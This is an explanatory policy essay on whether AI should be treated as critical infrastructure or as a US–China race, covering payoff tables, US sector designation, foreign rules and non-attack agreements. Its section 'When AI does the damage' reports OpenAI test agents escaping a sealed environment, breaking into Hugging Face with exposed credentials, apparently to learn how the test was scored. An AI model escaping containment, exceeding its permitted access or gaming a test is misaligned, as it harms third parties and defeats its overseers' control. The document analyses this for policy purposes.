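# AI as critical infrastructure and the Space Race analogy: which precedents for international coordination apply

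## What it means to treat AI as infrastructure or as a race

Officials and scholars who want states to coordinate on artificial intelligence (AI) usually argue from older cases, such as the treaty on outer space, the agency that inspects nuclear reactors, and the standards that let airliners cross borders. Which case seems to fit depends a good deal on how a person describes AI. Some describe it as critical infrastructure, meaning systems so vital that their loss would seriously harm a country's security, economy, health or safety. Others describe it as a race between the United States and China, often with the Cold War race to the Moon in mind. Under either description, the two governments would face the same practical difficulty of finding terms they can both accept and check for a technology that private firms build.

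### Three labels for one technology

The people who run a power grid or a payment network want above all to keep it running. Anyone who treats AI as infrastructure will likewise want spare capacity, fault reports, common technical standards and promises not to attack one another's systems. They will often be willing to share, since a network gains value as more people join it and faults tend to spread across borders.

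The physical case for treating AI as infrastructure is strong. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from the university's AI institute, counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times the number in any other country, and finds that a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. Whether AI meets any statute's definition of critical infrastructure is a separate legal question. The term also covers two worries that call for different agreements. One is that AI services will fail, and the other is that somebody will use AI to make other services fail. The Chinese official Chen Yixin had the second in mind when he warned, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026), that AI in hostile hands could threaten "critical information infrastructure".

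A race has a winner, and helping an opponent gives away part of the lead, so people who describe AI this way favour secrecy, speed and restricting the other side's supplies. President Donald Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in a September 2026 post quoted in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. Two months later he ranked the United States first and China second and added that "there really is no third place", according to the L.A. Times' *Trump says he'll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026).

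In *Promethean Rivalry*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Bill Drexel makes a full argument for treating AI as a race. He grants that the dangers of AI demand cooperation between the superpowers, but he expects very little of it. He thinks even near parity with an uncooperative China would be hazardous, because each country would drag the other's standards down. He therefore wants the United States to extend its lead as far as it can and use that lead to shape the world's norms. This plan looks less secure than he suggests, because by his own account America's decisive nuclear advantage over the Soviet Union was very short-lived. He also notes that the comparison is limited, since nuclear and space programmes pursued fairly specific goals, while AI changes many fields at once and has no obvious equivalent of the Moon landing.

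One objection to the word "race" is that it benefits AI companies. In *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, published in the Chinese state magazine *Beijing Review*, Edemilson Paraná (2026) writes that the language is "not politically neutral". He points out that American firms use competition with China to argue for data centres, energy and light regulation, and he cites OpenAI's statement that the United States "can and must win". The magazine has its own reasons to print this, but the observation about OpenAI holds because a company that sells AI gains from a policy of building more of it.

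A third label, strategic technology, applies to a technology that a state treats as a source of national power and tries to keep from rivals. People who use this label often speak of a race too, but a government can withhold a technology for decades without competing to reach a goal first. In November 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a US licence to export advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, as Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* reported. The rule was meant to stop Chinese companies from remotely renting the computing power they could not buy. Days later Trump threatened "tremendous penalties" against American firms that build data centres abroad, saying China would take the data centres.

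A data centre is infrastructure to a Malaysian bank that runs its software there, but an official in Washington may see the same data centre as giving away national power. Sharing the infrastructure is then incompatible with denying other countries the technology.

### Who builds AI, and who has the chips

Companies build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, whereas governments ran the first atomic bomb programme and the Moon landings. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of 500 systems from 2019 to 2025, found that companies' share of total performance grew rapidly while that of governments and universities shrank. The largest system in March 2025 was Colossus, owned by the American firm xAI, with 200,000 chips and hardware that cost $7 billion. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, five American companies (Amazon,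 Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute, the chips and computing time that train and run models, by the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

The United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models in Epoch's database of notable models, as charted by Dror Poleg, but the two countries are far from equal. According to the latest figures in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, from October 2026, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself.

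The older figures of 75% and 15%, which still circulate, resemble the shares in the 2025 supercomputer study. That study counted large installations, while Epoch AI works from customs and production records, so the difference between 15% and 10% doesn't prove that China has lost ground. The 10% is also uncertain. Epoch separately estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought into China computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of the country's total. A share by location also misses whatever computing power Chinese firms rent abroad. The top of the smuggling estimate is more than five times the bottom, which is a reason for caution about basing a treaty on counting chips.

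China trails the United States by less in AI models than in chips. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind in models. It would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if it could not follow American work closely, for example by training on the outputs of American models or adopting methods that American labs have already proved.

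The US government opposes slowing AI development. Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump sees AI leadership as a contest with China and wants minimal regulation. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told CBS News that China's government has also rejected calls to slow down, which it regards as an American attempt to assert technological dominance.

There is less evidence on the Chinese side. When Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, called for slower development, China's foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering" but took no position on speed in the remarks quoted by The Korea Times. President Xi Jinping speaks mostly of control. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, citing the state agency Xinhua, reports that at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 he urged Trump to coordinate with China to keep AI under human control.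 Trump told the same summit that his country opposes anything that would "control and stifle SI", short for "super intelligence", his administration's term for AI in general. The two leaders have since agreed to "some joint guardrails", without specifics. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have called for slower development, so they disagree with the US government on this point.

### When it pays to slow down

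A payoff table from game theory can show why two governments that both fear an accident might keep racing. In this one, each government either races or paces, which means developing frontier AI no faster than its safety work can follow. The scores are only illustrative. Higher is better, and the American score comes first in each cell.

| Prisoner's dilemma | China paces | China races |
|---|---|---|
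| **US paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **US races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China paces, the United States scores 5 by racing instead of 3, and if China races, it scores 1 instead of 0, so racing is better for it either way. The same is true for China, so both race and score 1, although both would score 3 if they both paced. Alex Capri of the National University of Singapore, quoted by CBS News, thinks the two countries are actually in this position.

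The table assumes that a country racing alone gets its prize without harm to itself. But an AI system that escapes its operators' control could also harm the country that built it, and haste makes such an accident more likely. Lowering the lone racer's score from 5 to 2, with the other scores unchanged, would account for this risk.

| Assurance game | China paces | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
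| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Pacing is now the best reply to pacing, because 3 beats 2. Racing remains the best reply to racing, because 1 beats 0. Each side wants to do whatever it expects the other to do, so the outcome turns on expectations. Let x be the chance, as Washington judges it, that China paces. Pacing earns the United States 3x on average, and racing earns 2x + (1 − x). Pacing is the better choice when

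3x > 2x + 1 − x, that is, when x > 1/2.

A government that thinks its rival is more likely than not to break an agreement to slow AI development will race, even if it would prefer that everyone slowed down.

Verification, or checking that the other party is keeping an agreement, works here by raising x. At x = 0.4, pacing earns 1.2 and racing earns 1.4. If inspections or satellite pictures raise x to 0.7, pacing earns 2.1 and racing earns 1.7. Restraint is then the better choice, even though the governments' goals and their attitudes toward each other haven't changed.

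The more dangerous they think a solo race would be, the less verification they need. If the lone racer's score, T, is below 3, pacing is the better choice once x exceeds 1/(4 − T). That threshold is one in three when T is 1 and two in three when T is 2.5. If T is 3 or higher, no amount of confidence makes pacing the better choice.

That last case includes the prisoner's dilemma, where being sure of the other side's restraint only makes cheating more tempting. Verification can still help there if a detected breach draws a response. Suppose the game repeats every year and each side answers a breach by racing from then on. Compared with steady mutual pacing, a side that cheats gains 2 points for every year it goes undetected and loses 2 for every year afterwards. If detection is quick and the game lasts long enough, the cheater ends up worse off. But the threat of racing won't deter cheating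 if a year's lead could settle the contest for good, as some advocates of racing believe.

### Which game the two countries are in

The parties disagree on the numbers. Amodei predicted in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers slowed down. Someone who believes that will set T very low. Trump told the November summit that AI is "almost completely good", which suggests a T much nearer to 5. This disagreement alone can prevent a bargain. If Washington sees a prisoner's dilemma and Beijing sees an assurance game, Washington will race, and Beijing will race too because it expects Washington to. Inspectors would not help until the two sides agreed more closely on the danger.

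Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, argue against the race view by its own standard of national self-interest. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot in the head. A runner who starts at mile 9.5 may sensibly run, but two runners side by side at the start should agree to cancel. Advocates of racing can reply that AI has no finish line and that each further step ahead may be worth more than the one before. Goldstein and Salib accept that this is possible but answer that racing would still be least rewarding near a tie, where the first steps ahead bring little benefit and the rival can match them.

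Goldstein and Salib's argument depends on the runners being level. They wrote after the Chinese company DeepSeek had matched some recent American models, but they doubted that China had caught up. A government with 72% of the chips may well think it is at mile 9.5. The runners in the footrace can also decide together to cancel it, whereas in the tables each side chooses alone and has to guess what the other will do. Goldstein and Salib address this problem later in the essay, where they propose a joint US–China laboratory at the frontier. They also argue that only the very best models need monitoring, and that building those models takes large, conspicuous industrial facilities.

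ChinaTalk questions a different number, the payoff of 0 for pacing alone. If Chinese laboratories advance partly by following American ones, they would have less to follow if the American ones slowed down. The article concludes that limiting American companies' compute would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. If pacing alone were worth more than 1 to the United States, then in the assurance game it would do better to pace whatever China did, and it would not need an agreement. The estimate is one analyst's, covers two particular scenarios, and does not include what China would gain by pacing alone.

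Matt Sheehan, also of Carnegie, proposes a similar approach to safety work, called "AI safety in parallel". Each country reduces risks because its own security requires it, whatever the other does. This seems right for measures such as testing models or guarding them against theft, but it does not address the pace of development, where each country still fears falling behind.

### Six questions for a precedent

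An old agreement is a useful precedent for AI only to the extent that its makers solved a similar problem. The parties matter because two hostile superpowers bargain differently from a dozen allies. A deal that worked among allies is little guide to what would work between Washington and Beijing. Ownership of the technology also matters, because a state can promise to limit its own missiles but needs laws or contracts to limit a company's data centres.

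For each precedent, we can ask what the agreement counted or controlled. Missiles and kilograms of uranium are easier to count than software, which is why so many proposals for AI focus on chips. We can also ask how a party would have detected a breach, and how soon, which gives some idea of how far the agreement could raise x.

The rest of the table lists what each side gained and what it could have gained by cheating. The last question is whether the arrangement survived a crisis, because one that holds only while relations are good gives little protection when a government most wants to break it.

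In The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*, Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the diplomacy group AI Safety Connect, recommends the ozone treaties as a model. Under the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments agreed on shared definitions and a place to compare data, but did not commit to cutting any ozone-destroying chemicals. Seven weeks later researchers published the discovery of a hole in the ozone layer, and within about two years governments had agreed on the binding Montreal Protocol. Miailhe hopes AI rules could follow the same path, from shared definitions to firm limits once the evidence is undeniable. The sequence is encouraging, and its first step required little of governments. But most of the trouble in AI comes from what a country could gain by racing ahead alone. Governments had almost nothing to gain that way in the ozone case, since none expected to dominate its rivals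 by releasing more of the chemicals.

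## Naming AI a critical infrastructure sector

American law has defined critical infrastructure since 2001. The statute, 42 U.S.C. 5195c, covers systems and assets, "whether physical or virtual", that are "so vital to the United States" that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a "debilitating impact" on security, national economic security, public health or safety. The Congressional Research Service traces the definition to the USA PATRIOT Act, passed after the attacks of 11 September. It adds that the wording presupposes that officials manage risk by identifying particular assets, ranking them and protecting them. Because an asset may be virtual, a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) could qualify, as could the building that houses them.

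### How a sector works

Presidents sort this infrastructure into sectors. There were 16 in August 2026, including energy, water, finance, dams and information technology. Each has a lead department, called its Sector Risk Management Agency. The Treasury, for example, leads for finance. The law firm Freshfields counts eight sectors under the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which works mainly through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

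The companies in a sector usually form a coordinating council, the government agencies form a matching one, and the two councils plan together. Many sectors also run an information sharing and analysis centre. For example, a bank that notices a new kind of intrusion can use the centre to send other banks the technical details before the same attackers reach them.

Much of this is voluntary, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA in the Driver's Seat Over Critical Infrastructure* describes the lead agencies as "non-regulatory". On 30 April 2024, President Joe Biden tried to strengthen the system with National Security Memorandum 22 (NSM-22), which replaced a directive more than a decade old, according to CISA's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience*. Its main additions, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces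 New National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure* (2024), were to make CISA the national coordinator, require the Secretary of Homeland Security to send the president a risk plan every two years, and require intelligence agencies to share more information with infrastructure owners.

Biden's officials also conceded that voluntary measures had fallen short and that companies needed mandatory minimum requirements. But a memorandum cannot create new legal powers, so agencies could impose requirements only under existing laws and would have to ask Congress for anything more. An industry that becomes a sector therefore gets a lead agency and a place in the planning, but not automatically a regulator.

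NSM-22 appears to be still in force, though perhaps not for long. Crowell & Moring's *Changes to Critical Infrastructure Requirements*, a law firm's briefing from January 2025, called its future under Trump unclear, and that March Trump ordered a review of it. A president can replace the memorandum with a signature, and the White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) calls for simpler governance of the sectors and fewer "redundant advisory bodies", though it does not mention NSM-22. The sector agencies are still working, and CISA's plans for the years to 2030, described in ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues 2030 Strategy to Bolster National Cyber Defense*, still give them a role.

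### Four tests for a new sector

In 2021 Congress told CISA to work out how the government should choose new critical infrastructure sectors. CISA proposed four tests: the candidate must be a coherent sector, its loss must be debilitating, existing rules must leave a gap, and coordination must bring a real benefit. In August 2026 *The Invisible Backbone*, a report by the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), applied the tests to AI and concluded that it passes all four. The report is the fullest case for designation so far.

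ARI defines the AI sector as the organisations, facilities, technologies and industries whose primary purpose is to develop, train, deploy or operate AI. This includes models and their weights, the data centres that run them, the design and manufacture of specialised chips, and the platforms that deliver AI to customers. Power, water and communications infrastructure remains in its existing sectors unless it is built specifically for AI, such as a data centre's on-site generator.

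This sector is so broad that it is hard to call coherent. A chip factory and a chatbot company belong to one supply chain, but they do different jobs and face different dangers. Most of the leading chips also come from factories in Taiwan, where an American agency has no authority. The Biden administration had already refused a similar request from the space industry. Officials said space was so ingrained in "many different sectors" that a separate one did not "make sense". ARI replies that space already had regulators, while AI has none of comparable reach. This does not address the officials' objection, which was about how widely other sectors use space systems. That objection applies to AI too, because ARI's own case rests on how widely other sectors use it.

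ARI has plenty of evidence that people use AI, but this doesn't show that they depend on it enough for its loss to be debilitating. In a 2024 survey it cites, 64% of federal employees used AI applications at least several times a week, but an office that loses its chatbot for a day can usually carry on. One of ARI's footnotes cites a 2025 study in which 60% of organisations had evaluated enterprise-grade generative AI tools but only 5% had put them into production. Adoption has grown since then, so the 5% figure probably understates today's dependence.

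The case for naming AI critical infrastructure is stronger for the shared data centres it runs on. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 63% of the American data centre market, according to ClearanceJobs, a news site for people who work in national security. A failure at one of them could interrupt hospitals, banks and government offices at the same time. Software written with AI is another weak point. In July 2025 an attacker inserted malicious instructions into the official version of Amazon's coding assistant, which had 964,000 installations. Only a syntax error stopped the instructions from running.

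Training is less urgent by this test. ARI notes that losing 0.1% of data packets can stall a training run, which would be expensive for the company, but the public would lose no service that day. An official who sees AI as a strategic technology would consider training more urgent, because the next lead comes from it. The choice of which data centre to guard first therefore depends on whether the official sees AI as critical infrastructure or as a strategic technology.

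ARI's evidence that existing rules leave a gap mostly concerns threats that other industries don't face. Attackers can poison the data from which a model learns, steal its weights, or use "distillation", which means training a rival model on its answers. The research institute RAND found 38 distinct ways to steal weights. The bioeconomy's bid to become a sector failed because of the objection that its risks "were not unique enough", and these threats are unusual enough to answer that objection. But a thief who copies a model leaves the original running. The United States would lose some of its lead, which is serious, yet it would not suffer the "incapacity or destruction" that the statute describes.

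AI's strongest qualification for designation is that it would benefit from coordination. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, reports that designated industries get incident response, security software and real-time threat intelligence, often for free. Matt Hayden, a former DHS official, told Johnson that he expects the government to cover frontier models eventually, perhaps through the existing information technology sector.

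The government could provide some of this help without creating a sector. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an information sharing centre for AI under DHS, according to SC Media's *AI-powered cyber defenses for critical infrastructure advanced by Trump 'action plan'*. A biotechnology bill may offer another model. It would have DHS protect the industry "without adding a new sector", mainly by placing its companies in existing ones, according to The Legal 500's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology And Biomanufacturing As Critical Infrastructure* (2026). A similar approach would suit AI's data centres, which pass CISA's tests more easily than the models do.

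### What Washington had done by December 2026

ARI wants the president to name AI a critical infrastructure sector in a new national security memorandum. A lead agency would then write security standards for the whole supply chain and identify the companies whose failure would do the most damage. It could also coordinate financing, faster building permits and the use of the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct industrial production. Companies in the sector would come under a 2022 act that directs CISA to require reports of serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. ARI also asks Congress for a task force to audit the physical, digital and personnel security of AI data centres and develop standards that the government could enforce.

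In late April 2026, a House subcommittee heard witnesses on the narrower question of whether data centres should be their own sector. Its chairman, Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, complained that the current framework "does not clearly answer" which agency should understand the risk, work with the industry or lead the response to an attack. Several security specialists who spoke to ClearanceJobs were more cautious. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs said that Washington tends to name things critical "without building the machinery needed to protect" them. Matt Wyckhouse of Finite State supported designation but pointed out that an attack might begin much earlier in the supply chain, for example with tampered firmware, which guards and fences would not stop.

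The administration has moved toward protecting data centres without making AI a critical infrastructure sector. Its March 2026 cyber strategy lists them with the power grid, water utilities and hospitals, as Mondaq's *White House's New Cyber Strategy And Executive Order Seek To Deter Adversaries* explains. CISA's October 2026 strategy includes "superintelligence" among the new technologies to secure, according to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out of US critical* (2026). CISA is probably using the word as the administration does, to mean AI in general. The agency also plans to shift effort from preparing for every possible hazard to the systems whose disruption would do the most harm, as MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure* reports. That approach could benefit a few large cloud companies even without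 a sector of their own.

In late November, the White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America's Critical Infrastructure* (2026) announced further work on federal systems. Days earlier, Boguslaw's *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (2026) described industry groups as still pushing for a designation.

According to ExecutiveGov, House Republicans introduced four bills on AI and cybersecurity. Ogles's SECURE IT Act would write into law DHS's existing role as lead agency for information technology. It would strengthen CISA's claim to any AI company that counts as an IT company, but would not create an AI sector.

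Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take control in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming committee leaders were already lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees. *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Representative Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, plans a large data centre bill on electricity costs, water use and secret deals with local officials. Landsman wants to protect people from the burdens of data centres, a different aim from that of Ogles, who wants to protect the centres from attack. The new Congress could pass both bills, but it will have to divide its attention between them.

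### When AI does the damage

Designation is meant to protect an asset from outsiders, but much of the danger from AI comes from what the AI itself might do. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, in an environment that was supposed to be sealed. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. They took 17,600 actions over about four and a half days and used exposed passwords or keys to enter accounts on four other services, according to SC Media's *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later*.

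METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. No foreign power was involved and nobody had stolen a model.

In this episode, OpenAI's system did harm because it was working, whereas the statute describes the loss of a system that is incapacitated or destroyed. Stronger fences, background checks for staff and protection of the weights would not have stopped the agents.

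ARI's sector would probably have included both companies, and Hugging Face could have received help with its response. The duty to report is less useful here. It applies to the company that suffers an incident, so Hugging Face would have had to report the break-in, but it is less clear whether OpenAI would have had to report anything. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July anyway, and OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Before then, even a strict reporting deadline would have had little effect on OpenAI, because it didn't know it had anything to report.

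ARI includes the systems for evaluating and aligning models in its proposed sector and asks developers to attend to safety as well as security. A lead agency could therefore address the objection directly by writing standards for containing agents under test. But ARI's detailed proposals are mostly about keeping attackers out, and an agency could adopt all of them without setting any rules for how a company tests its own models.

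SC Media's commentary cites the Hugging Face breach as a reason for designating AI as critical infrastructure, but warns against using the designation as a "regulatory hammer". It mainly advises organisations to prepare to recover quickly, which would help the next victim but place no requirements on the developer.

Two of the House Republican bills come closer to addressing the problem. The ROOT CAUSE Act would set up a board within CISA to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI, and recommend ways to prevent similar ones. The board could not regulate or punish anyone, which might make companies more willing to talk to it. The AI INSIGHT Act would help agencies see which AI agents are on their networks, limit what each agent can reach, and shut agents down if necessary. Those are the right controls for an agent that misbehaves, but the bill covers only federal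 civilian systems, and OpenAI's agents escaped from a private company's test.

### Who pays and who leads

Boguslaw objects to designation on other grounds, arguing that it would bring the AI industry more public money and let companies and federal police share more information about the industry's critics. He does not name his sources for the surveillance claim, and sharing information about threats is also a normal part of the system for dams and hospitals. His concern is still reasonable when companies face protests outside their offices, because a loose definition of a threat could include the protesters. A designation could address this by allowing companies to share only technical signs of an attack.

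The worry about money has firmer support, since ARI lists financing and faster permits among the benefits. Designation might lead investors to expect the government to rescue a failing company, though it would not require a rescue. That expectation is especially likely if an agency publishes a list of "Systemically Important Entities", a term ARI takes from NSM-22. Large banks with a similar status must hold extra capital. ARI proposes security standards for AI companies but no limits on their borrowing, so a listed company could borrow more cheaply without becoming financially safer. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, spoke of a government "backstop" for the industry's borrowing, then said after criticism that the company was not seeking one.

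ARI replies that no private company can defend itself against a hostile state. A company will guard its own trade secrets, but it has little reason to pay for the security of everyone who relies on it. This is a good argument for sharing intelligence and funding security research, but a weaker one for subsidising construction, because building more data centres does not make the existing ones safer.

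The agencies are also likely to fight over who leads, as Hayden predicts. ARI's report doesn't recommend a lead agency, but its co-author Jessica Maksimov told Johnson that CISA makes the most sense because it already works across many industries. The Commerce and Treasury departments, however, have been more prominent in AI under Trump, and Commerce houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which ARI wants to help write the security guidance.

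CISA would enter that contest with roughly 1,000 fewer staff than it had in January 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Bacon, Walkinshaw Push Congress to Strengthen CISA Amid Rising AI Cyber Threats*. Don Bacon, a Republican, and James Walkinshaw, a Democrat, want Congress to rebuild the agency. Without more people, CISA would have to take staff from the sectors it already looks after, or leave AI with a lead agency in name only.

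### Britain, the European Union and China

Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, its first addition since space and defence in 2015. The designation covers the buildings and the data they hold. It gave operators closer government support in an emergency but no new legal duties. The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, set out such duties for larger data centres. Cloud providers have had separate obligations since 2018. None of these measures treats an AI model as infrastructure.

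The European Union places duties on companies. Under the NIS2 Directive of 2022, providers of data centre and cloud services must manage their cyber risks, give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and send a fuller notification within 72 hours. A companion law, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, covers threats such as sabotage and natural disasters, but it exempts digital infrastructure from most of its duties because NIS2 already applies.

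Neither directive lists AI models. The EU regulates them through its AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose to others. The EU therefore has separate rules for the security of computers and the behavior of models, and a case like the Hugging Face breach would raise questions under both. The United States could do the same, but designating AI a critical infrastructure sector would address only the security of the computers.

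China's rules, in force since September 2021, protect "critical information infrastructure". The term covers important networks and information systems in fields such as energy, finance, transport and public communications if their failure or a leak of their data could seriously endanger national security or the public interest. Each field's regulator decides which systems qualify and tells their operators, who must then assess their risks every year and favour secure, trustworthy suppliers. A cloud platform can qualify if it supports important services. The rules don't mention AI models, and China regulates what chatbots produce through separate measures.

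China has also used these rules against American suppliers. In May 2023, its internet regulator told operators of critical information infrastructure to stop buying from the American memory chip maker Micron after a review found security risks in its products. Washington's March 2026 cyber strategy also calls for removing "adversary vendors and products" from American infrastructure. Both governments see protecting infrastructure as a good reason to shut out the other country's companies, though people who think of AI as infrastructure may be more willing to share than people who think of it as a race.

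## Agreements not to attack each other's infrastructure

Besides guarding their own infrastructure, rival governments can agree not to attack each other's. India and Pakistan made such an agreement about their nuclear sites in 1988, and it has lasted through a war, several near-wars and the fighting of May 2025. The United States and China could make a similar agreement about data centres. But some strategists want those data centres to stay exposed to attack, a problem that India and Pakistan never had.

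### India and Pakistan's yearly lists

In 1986 and 1987 the Indian army held a huge exercise called Brasstacks, and Pakistani leaders feared it was cover for an attack. The two governments signed their agreement not to attack each other's nuclear facilities on 31 December 1988, and it came into force in January 1991.

The *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (1988), reproduced in full by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, bars each country from taking part in or encouraging any action "aimed at causing the destruction of, or damage to" a nuclear installation in the other. Protected sites include reactors, plants that enrich uranium or make and reprocess fuel, and stores with significant quantities of radioactive material. Every 1 January each side must tell the other the latitude and longitude of its installations.

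The agreement has no inspectors and hardly needs them. Inspectors look for things a government could hide, such as a forbidden weapon, but a country would know at once if its reactor were bombed. A government could leave a site off its list, and the Stanley Center's *Through the Sands of Time* (2024) cautiously describes the lists as covering "at least a set" of each country's facilities. But an omission mostly hurts the country that makes it, because the other side can't deliberately avoid a site it doesn't know about.

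Secret sabotage is harder to deal with. The ban is broad enough to cover a computer virus, but the text has no procedure for working out who sent it. Iranian engineers saw centrifuges fail for months before outside researchers identified the Stuxnet worm in 2010. The agreement also sets no penalty for a breach and does not protect ordinary power stations, dams or air bases.

The crisis of 2025 seriously tested the agreement. In April, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir, India suspended a 1960 water-sharing treaty with Pakistan. In May the two countries traded missile and drone strikes for four days. Claims spread online that India had hit a suspected nuclear storage site at Kirana Hills, but India's air force denied them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, reported no release of radiation. On 1 January 2026 the governments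 exchanged lists of their nuclear sites for the 35th year running, according to *India, Pak exchange list of nuke sites*.

A University of Maryland study, *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack*, draws on declassified documents and interviews and finds that both countries complied in peace and in conflict. It is harder to show that the agreement caused their restraint. Fallout drifts across borders, and an attack on a nuclear site could start a nuclear war, so both countries had strong reasons not to attack anyway. The lists of nuclear sites that the two countries exchange probably help most by making a mistaken attack less likely.

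Washington and Beijing could exchange similar lists without revealing much, since large data centres are hard to hide. But the 1988 text covers only sites "in the other country", so a copy of it would not protect an American company's data centre in the Gulf. It also would not bind a third country such as Iran.

### Cyberattacks and the law of war

Governments have made a looser promise about cyberattacks. In 2015 a United Nations group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on a voluntary norm that a state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that violates its duties under international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure. UN members reaffirmed the norm in 2021. Each state decides which infrastructure it considers critical, so if the United States made AI a critical infrastructure sector, it would also be telling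 other governments that it expects the norm to cover AI.

The norm has a poor record. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. In 2024, American agencies reported that hackers working for China had entered energy, water and transport networks, apparently preparing to disrupt them in a crisis. China denied it. It is unclear whether the norm forbids such preparations, because the intruders had not yet damaged anything. In *Clouds of war* (2026), UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, hopes that a new UN forum on cyber security, the Global Mechanism, will discuss how to protect infrastructure that both civilians and armed forces use.

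In war, an attacker may target only military objectives. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) defines these as objects that make an effective contribution to military action and whose destruction or capture would offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined the treaty, but Just Security's legal analysis *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* treats this definition as universally accepted.

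The Protocol generally forbids attacks on dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, even when they are military objectives, if an attack could release floodwater or radiation and cause severe civilian losses. This special protection lapses if, for example, a nuclear station's electricity directly supports military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support. The 1988 agreement has no such exception and also covers enrichment plants, which the Protocol's rule does not. Data centres have no special protection, because destroying one releases nothing comparable.

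### What Iran hit in the Gulf

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated against several Gulf states. On 1 March its drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and a strike near a third data centre, in Bahrain, damaged it too. Reuters' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* quotes AWS's account of structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting.

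AWS divides each of its regions into at least three zones so that one can take over if another fails. The drones knocked out two of the three Emirati zones at the same time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that this disrupted banking, payment and ride-hailing services across the Gulf for more than 24 hours. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) noted that the disruption stayed in the region, unlike the global outages caused by earlier software faults at AWS.

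The damage lasted much longer than the first reports suggested. A second Bahraini zone failed in April, taking the whole region offline. On 15 September AWS acknowledged that it could not recover data customers had kept only in Bahrain or in one of the Emirati zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). Most customers had already moved. That month The Wall Street Journal counted more than 130 services still disrupted in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain, with only five working again in each (*The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*).

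It is unclear whether Iran meant to hit the Bahraini site. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) relays a claim in Iran's state media that the Revolutionary Guards chose it because it supported American military operations. The lawyers at Just Security thought the drone might have had another target nearby.

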